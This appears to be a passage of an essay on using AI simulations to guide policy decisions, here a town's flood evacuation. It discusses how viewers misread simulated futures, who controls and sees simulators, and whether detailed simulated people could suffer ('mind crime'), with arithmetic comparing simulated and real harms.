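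All of these studies measured the accuracy of forecasts, not the quality of decisions. A forecast can improve without changing any decision. The town evacuates whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent, so correcting an estimate from 40 to 60 per cent does not change what it does, but correcting one from 8 to 12 per cent makes it evacuate, which saves an average of 0.2 units. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports that in business, too, the forecast with the smallest error does not necessarily lead to the best result.

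The defenders also assume that viewers consider the whole ensemble. An official who watches only the most dramatic run still pictures a single future, though more vividly, and may be worse off than before.

### Rules for viewing

Several simple rules might preserve the benefits of an ensemble and limit the distortion. None of the experiments above tested them on people watching simulated futures, so the case for each is indirect.

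The town could write down its criteria before anyone looks at the simulations, such as evacuating if more than five of fifty runs show a flood. Vivid scenes would then have less influence on the decision. Carroll's football experiment slightly supports this, since imagining a season changed predictions about the invitation but not about the team's record. The officials should probably not write down the answer they expect and then use the simulator to check it, because Ming's least accurate forecasters did that.

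An independent forecast is still valuable if somebody else makes the comparison. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a rule for combining human and model judgements. Its data include 1,055 geopolitical forecasts by 111 people who had not seen any model's predictions. The town could ask two forecasters to estimate the risk without the simulator and two others to estimate it with the simulator, then have a fifth person examine any large disagreement.

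Showing the probability before the pictures seems sensible, but viewers may give a number they saw ten minutes ago less weight than the scene in front of them. The display could keep "8 of 50 runs" on the screen throughout. It could also limit replays, since four rounds of imagining changed the students' ratings.

The options are hard to treat equally, because giving each the same number of runs and the same viewing time does not make them equally easy to picture. A minute of rising water will affect most people more than a minute of closed shops. The designers could show the cost of evacuating through one family that loses a week's pay, but then they would be deciding how sad to make each option. A plain map of water depths and a table of costs would avoid this, but would also give up the chance to make officials take a neglected danger seriously. The better display therefore depends on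 whether the town is more likely to neglect the danger or overreact to it.

Rival simulators help only if they differ. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, discussion improves forecasts between different language models, but not between copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also helps to stop them following one another. A weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one that makes the same errors. The town would therefore gain more from a simple flood model built by the regional water authority than from a second copy of its own simulator.

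If advocates present the rival results, the town should limit how much each can say, so that the side with the faster AI can't win by making more claims. Equal word limits and a pause between messages would recreate the conditions in which Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its advantage. Officials would also need someone to check the claims, since people in the experiments could not tell by instinct which claims were accurate.

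A more drastic rule is to make the system withhold its answer. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and never supplied a forecast. In this group, 30 per cent reasoned with the model properly, compared with 21 per cent in the main study. Those who would otherwise have copied the answer scored about the same as people without AI. Participants rated the model only 1 or 2 out of 10, and officials in a hurry would probably switch to another system.

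The most informative test compares people who use the simulator with a control group that decides without it. Both groups should have the same time and summary figures, because people who think harder about a question may do better with or without a simulator. Schoenegger and colleagues gave their control group a weaker chatbot for this reason.

A trial comparing officials' choices with and without a simulator needs many decisions. Suppose officials choose correctly 60 per cent of the time without it and 70 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 350 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. No town faces that many storms, but a national agency could collect enough decisions by having officials from many towns make choices about past storms that they do not recognise. A finance ministry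 could not do the same for tax reforms, because there are too few of them and nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out.

### Who asks, who sees and who owns the simulator

Rules for viewers do not apply to the people who choose what to simulate. If the council asks only whether to evacuate or stay, no run will include a higher flood barrier or buses for residents without cars. Residents of the low streets might have asked about both. Letting them add options before the runs begin takes little more than computing time.

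The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of options. Kahneman and Tversky noticed an ambiguity in questions about remote possibilities, such as what would follow if a civil war broke out in Saudi Arabia. A person can imagine the country as it is and add a war, or first imagine the changes that would make a war likely. A ministry that asked what would happen if unemployment doubled would face the same ambiguity. One simulation would add the unemployed to a healthy economy and show a larger bill for benefits. The other would also include the failing banks that had put people out of work. Whoever sets up the simulation chooses between these, and the viewers may never learn of the choice.

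When only one party has a simulator, it can profit from what the others do not know. Suppose a developer is selling 100 houses by the river. Ten have a 10 per cent chance of flooding each year, and only the developer knows which ten. The other 90 have a 1 per cent chance, so the average is 1.9 per cent. If a flood costs £50,000, buyers who know only the average expect to lose £950 a year, but those who buy the ten riskier houses will lose an average of £5,000 a year.

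Someone with a private simulator of people could likewise rehearse a campaign on simulated voters before trying it on real ones. For now this advantage is probably smaller than the developer's, because the models Li and Ji tested were poor at estimating how much a message would change people's views.

Hackenburg and colleagues discuss unequal access to persuasive AI, and their reasoning applies to simulators too. Companies, campaigns and governments that can afford the best systems may gain influence over those that cannot. If the systems become cheap, small charities and local groups could gain instead. Even with equal access, suppliers can still decide which positions their models will argue for. The supplier of a simulator could similarly decide which questions it will answer and which assumptions all customers share. Buyers who checked the developer's figures on a simulator from the developer's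 own supplier would be relying on the same model of the river.

Publishing the results would help the house buyers, but an evacuation map would also help burglars. A town could publish the decision, the criteria and the number of runs that showed a flood, and give the street-by-street map only to the emergency services. Residents would then have to trust the council's account of what it withheld, unless an outside auditor could see every run and the questions that produced it.

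## Whether simulated people could be harmed

In some runs of a town's flood simulation, residents lose their homes and some drown. In today's simulators, these residents are a few numbers or some lines of text, and hardly anyone thinks they suffer. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that a far more detailed simulation could contain people who actually experience the flood. If it did, a town that simulated hundreds of disasters to avoid a real one would harm the people in those simulations.

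The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines it as the mistreatment of a computational process that has moral value, which can happen even if the AI affects nothing outside its box. Sandboxes, fixed end dates and lists of approved answers protect people outside a simulation but not anyone inside it. Restricting the AI to being a tool doesn't protect them either. According to *What is mindcrime?*, a short explainer, a request for a detailed simulation of a policy could produce realistic copies of everyone the policy affects, along with their suffering.

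### Models that might be people

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), six years before Bostrom's book, by analogy with astronomy. Early models of the planets looked little like the solar system, but the more precise models that led astronomers to Neptune followed a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. An AI that predicted people as precisely might likewise need a model that works the way a person does. If asked whether it was conscious, this model would say yes, for much the same reason as the person it copied.

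An AI searching for the best model of the world would reject many others. Yudkowsky imagines trillions of rejected models that are people, who "die when they are disproven". Hibbard's learner is an extreme case because, in theory, it scores every program that might describe the world. The harm could therefore occur while engineers are building the world model, before anyone asks to see a future.

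*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers software that copies the function of a particular brain. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher, expects no easy way to prove whether software suffers, so he recommends assuming that an emulated mouse may feel what a real mouse feels, and sparing it pain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that he once realised he was deleting a neural network by switching off his computer. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was walking on, but that a complex enough network might deserve concern.

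The argument that simulated people could be harmed has three premises: that a computation can be enough for experience, that accurate prediction requires such a computation, and that the interests of whoever has the experience count morally.

### Whether a computation can feel anything

Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* supports the premise about experience with a thought experiment. While you are unconscious, someone replaces your neurons with artificial ones that do the same job. When you wake up, you cannot tell the difference, which suggests that experience depends on what the parts do, not on what they are made of. Extending this conclusion to software is less secure, because artificial neurons still send one another real signals, whereas a program may only calculate what the signals would be.

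The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down. Those who think simulated people could have experiences answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that a chess program really plays chess. The disagreement is about whether a simulated experience would be a real one, as a simulated calculation is, or only a representation, as a simulated fire is.

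Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system. According to the theory, an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, even when it runs a perfect simulation of a brain. If that is correct, the town could simulate floods on ordinary chips with little risk of harming simulated people, though chips wired like a brain might be conscious. Many researchers reject the theory, and Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, says that there is no consensus on which entities are conscious. He estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if nothing halts technological progress in the next century.

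### Whether a forecast needs minds

A forecast of a crowd doesn't need to model any mind in detail, because the share of residents who leave can be predictable even when their individual choices are not. Today's simulated populations also provide evidence against the premise that forecasts need such detail. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were barely more accurate when given hundreds of answers from the people they simulated, and in Li and Ji's study, simple regressions predicted the effects of persuasion better than language models playing individual people did.

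Arbital's article *Mindcrime* says that an efficient model might work with a range of possible people without computing any particular one, but could still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. Yudkowsky likewise writes that nobody knows whether leaving out details prevents consciousness, because the parts that stand in for the details still interact.

This reply is stronger for predictions about individuals than for predictions about crowds. To predict how many people would move abroad to avoid a tax, a ministry needs a rate, which it can estimate from earlier taxes. No such rate exists for how a foreign leader would answer an ultimatum that nobody has issued before, so a better forecast may require a closer model of how she thinks.

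### Whether their interests count

Some moral theories would dismiss the concern even if simulated people were conscious. In a passage quoted by Inverse, Sandberg describes "indirect" theories, on which animals deserve no consideration for their own sake and people's duties towards them are duties to humanity. If simulated residents had the same status, the town would only have to worry about how watching so many drownings affected its officials. A simulated child's agony would be harmless if nobody saw it. Few people who believed the agony was real would accept that, so the premise that conscious simulated people's suffering matters for its own sake is probably the hardest to reject.

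Interests can also count to different degrees. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post treats personhood as a sliding scale, caring less about a dog than a human, and even less about a fly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. On those accounts, a simulated resident with plans of her own might have interests that could be harmed, even if the theories that deny consciousness to computers are right and she feels nothing.

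### A billion simulated lives

Suppose an ensemble has 1,000 runs that each simulate 1 million people in detail, for a total of 1 billion simulated lives. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that these people have experiences, the expected number of conscious people is 1,000.

The town can compare this kind of harm with the harm it hopes to prevent. Suppose that a flood would injure *H* people if they stayed, that the chance of a flood is *q*, and that the town simulates staying *N* times. A perfect warning would prevent *qH* real injuries on average. The runs contain about *NqH* simulated injuries. If *p* is the probability that simulated people feel them, and each counts as much as a real one, the two harms are equal when:

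*p* × *NqH* = *qH*, so *p* = 1/*N*

With 1,000 runs, the simulation does more expected harm than it can prevent if *p* is above 0.1 per cent. With fifty runs, the limit is 2 per cent. A larger ensemble is better at finding rare disasters, but the limit on *p* is lower. Reusing the results raises the limit, which would be 10 per cent if the same 1,000 runs guided decisions in 100 similar storms.

Critics reply that such calculations give speculative probabilities too much weight. The one-in-a-million chance is a guess, and nobody could say why it should not be one in a billion. Because the argument multiplies this guess by the number of lives, the expected harm from a large enough simulation would outweigh any real benefit. The expected figure of 1,000 conscious people is also misleading, since probably either nearly all of the billion are conscious or none are.

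A commenter on Arbital's article suspects that any sufficiently large computation, even a multiplication, would probably create sentient life by accident. Anyone who gave this a tiny probability and multiplied it, without any limit, by all the world's computing might conclude that people should switch off their computers.

The critics are right about probabilities that rest only on an inability to rule something out, but their reply is weaker where there are positive reasons for concern, as with a working copy of a human brain. Saad thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that conscious simulations will become feasible and, if they do, about a 40 per cent chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that they are conscious. Together these give a probability of about 24 per cent, which is not tiny, though both figures are one philosopher's guesses.

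For now, computing power strongly limits brain emulation. Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate one human brain differ by many powers of ten. If each brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a supercomputer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need about 12 days to simulate one second in the lives of a billion people. This limit makes an accident on that scale unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller ones, because a conscious model might need much less computation than a whole brain.

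### Simulating less

The simplest precaution is to model groups rather than individuals. A town could divide its residents into 200 neighbourhoods and describe each with twenty numbers, such as the share of households with a car. These 4,000 numbers are clearly not a mind. The town could not follow one family through the storm, but it would lose little accuracy as long as detailed models of individuals predict no better than they do now.

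If the town does need to simulate individuals, it can limit what they contain. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. This approach suits some medical research better than a flood simulation, because fear is part of what makes people leave. Simulated residents without fear might all stay at home. The designers could replace fear with a single number that raises the chance of leaving, and could update each resident only when she has a decision to make. In a three-day storm, that might mean three steps per resident instead of 4,320, one for each minute.

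Saad sees a similar opportunity in vaccine research, where unconscious simulated subjects could replace people who volunteer to be infected. The simulated subjects would have to be detailed enough to produce accurate results, but not so detailed that they feel ill. Nobody knows whether both are possible for every research question.

Stopping rules reduce the number of bad hours without changing the model. If the town needs only the number of floods, each run can stop when water reaches the first houses, before anyone drowns. The operator can also stop adding runs once it is clear whether the chance of a flood is above the town's threshold of 10 per cent. If 12 of the first 20 runs show a flood, the town does not need another 980, because a true chance of 10 per cent would produce that many floods in fewer than one in 10 million sets of 20 runs. However, stopping a run early prevents the town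 from learning how many people a flood would hurt, and might itself be a harm if the people in the run were conscious.

### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposes a nonperson predicate, a test that examines a program and returns either "not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "not a person" for a program that is a person. Engineers can use several such tests together, since a program is safe to run if any one of them returns "not a person".

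A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this definition but would be useless. A useful test must also clear programs complex enough to predict people well, which is difficult. Arbital warns that no broad type of program is inherently safe. Even a model of gravity could, in principle, contain bodies whose movements work as a computer that runs a person. Searching for accuracy makes this worse, because if a rule excludes every program it identifies as a person, the most accurate program left may be a person it missed.

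The test must also avoid running the program, because an engineer who starts a simulation and asks the people inside whether they are conscious has already taken the risk. Asking an advanced AI to define a person could carry a similar risk, because it might work out the answer by simulating people who think about the question.

A commenter called Paul doubts that the problem is this hard. He expects a capable AI to predict which computations people would object to, and to avoid the doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky answers that predicting people's judgements about consciousness could require detailed models of people. Paul's approach looks more practical for simulated futures, because a town can usually avoid a doubtful case by using a coarser model. Yudkowsky's objection matters more for an AI that has to understand individual people closely.

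### Ending, repeating and storing a run

When a run ends, so do the simulated lives in it. Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. Deleting a run could be painless but would still be irreversible. If the operator keeps a copy of the final state, someone could restart the run, so the ending would be more like a pause. Sandberg also describes partial deaths, in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only the memories formed since that backup.

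Arbital lists storing the simulated people as a possible precaution, along with making them happy or at least free of suffering. But an operator who stored a billion residents would still have to decide whether to restart them, for how long and in what kind of world. Sandberg writes that early brain scans might produce damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to care for and might not be allowed to switch off. He is uncertain whether storing them while trying to make a better version would be acceptable.

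He also leaves open whether an emulation could volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup replaced it afterwards. The town's simulated residents would not have that choice, because asking for their consent would reveal the simulation to them, and they might then stop behaving like the real residents.

Whether a simulated person's suffering could be repeated depends partly on how the operator stores the run. To save storage, an operator might keep only the run's starting point and its random numbers, and recompute the rest whenever someone wanted to watch. Each viewing would then repeat the computation, including any parts that involved suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact repeat adds a second experience or only reproduces the first. The operator can avoid the question by saving every state of the run, so that viewers read the results without recomputing them.

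### A record that someone had to compute

Static place AI, which would let people explore a finished record of simulated worlds, is the most extreme version of this approach. Nothing in the record changes, so on most views that tie experience to computation, the people in it feel nothing while a visitor looks around. Reducing Suffering's thought experiment similarly requires a working brain to read a memory, whatever medium stores it. On these views, viewing a recorded flood would cause no new suffering, just as watching a film of an injury does not hurt the injured person again.

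A thought experiment published by the philosopher Tim Maudlin in 1989 makes this less certain. He imagined a machine that only steps through a recorded sequence but has idle parts that would have handled any other sequence. According to many computational theories, a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to different inputs. On these theories, adding the idle parts would turn the playback into a computation, and perhaps into an experience, even though the parts never move. The case is a problem for those theories, but it also shows that playing a record is hard to distinguish from running a program.

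Even if the finished record is harmless, people in it may have suffered while a program was computing it. A record limits the harm to a single computation, however many people visit it, whereas an interactive simulation computes new events for every visitor. But a record of all possible futures would require computing the worst ones too. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a country of 1 million people would produce about 10<sup>15</sup> simulated lives, most of them in futures that nobody would look at. Static place AI is meant to eventually let visitors enter these worlds and change them, which would start the computation again.
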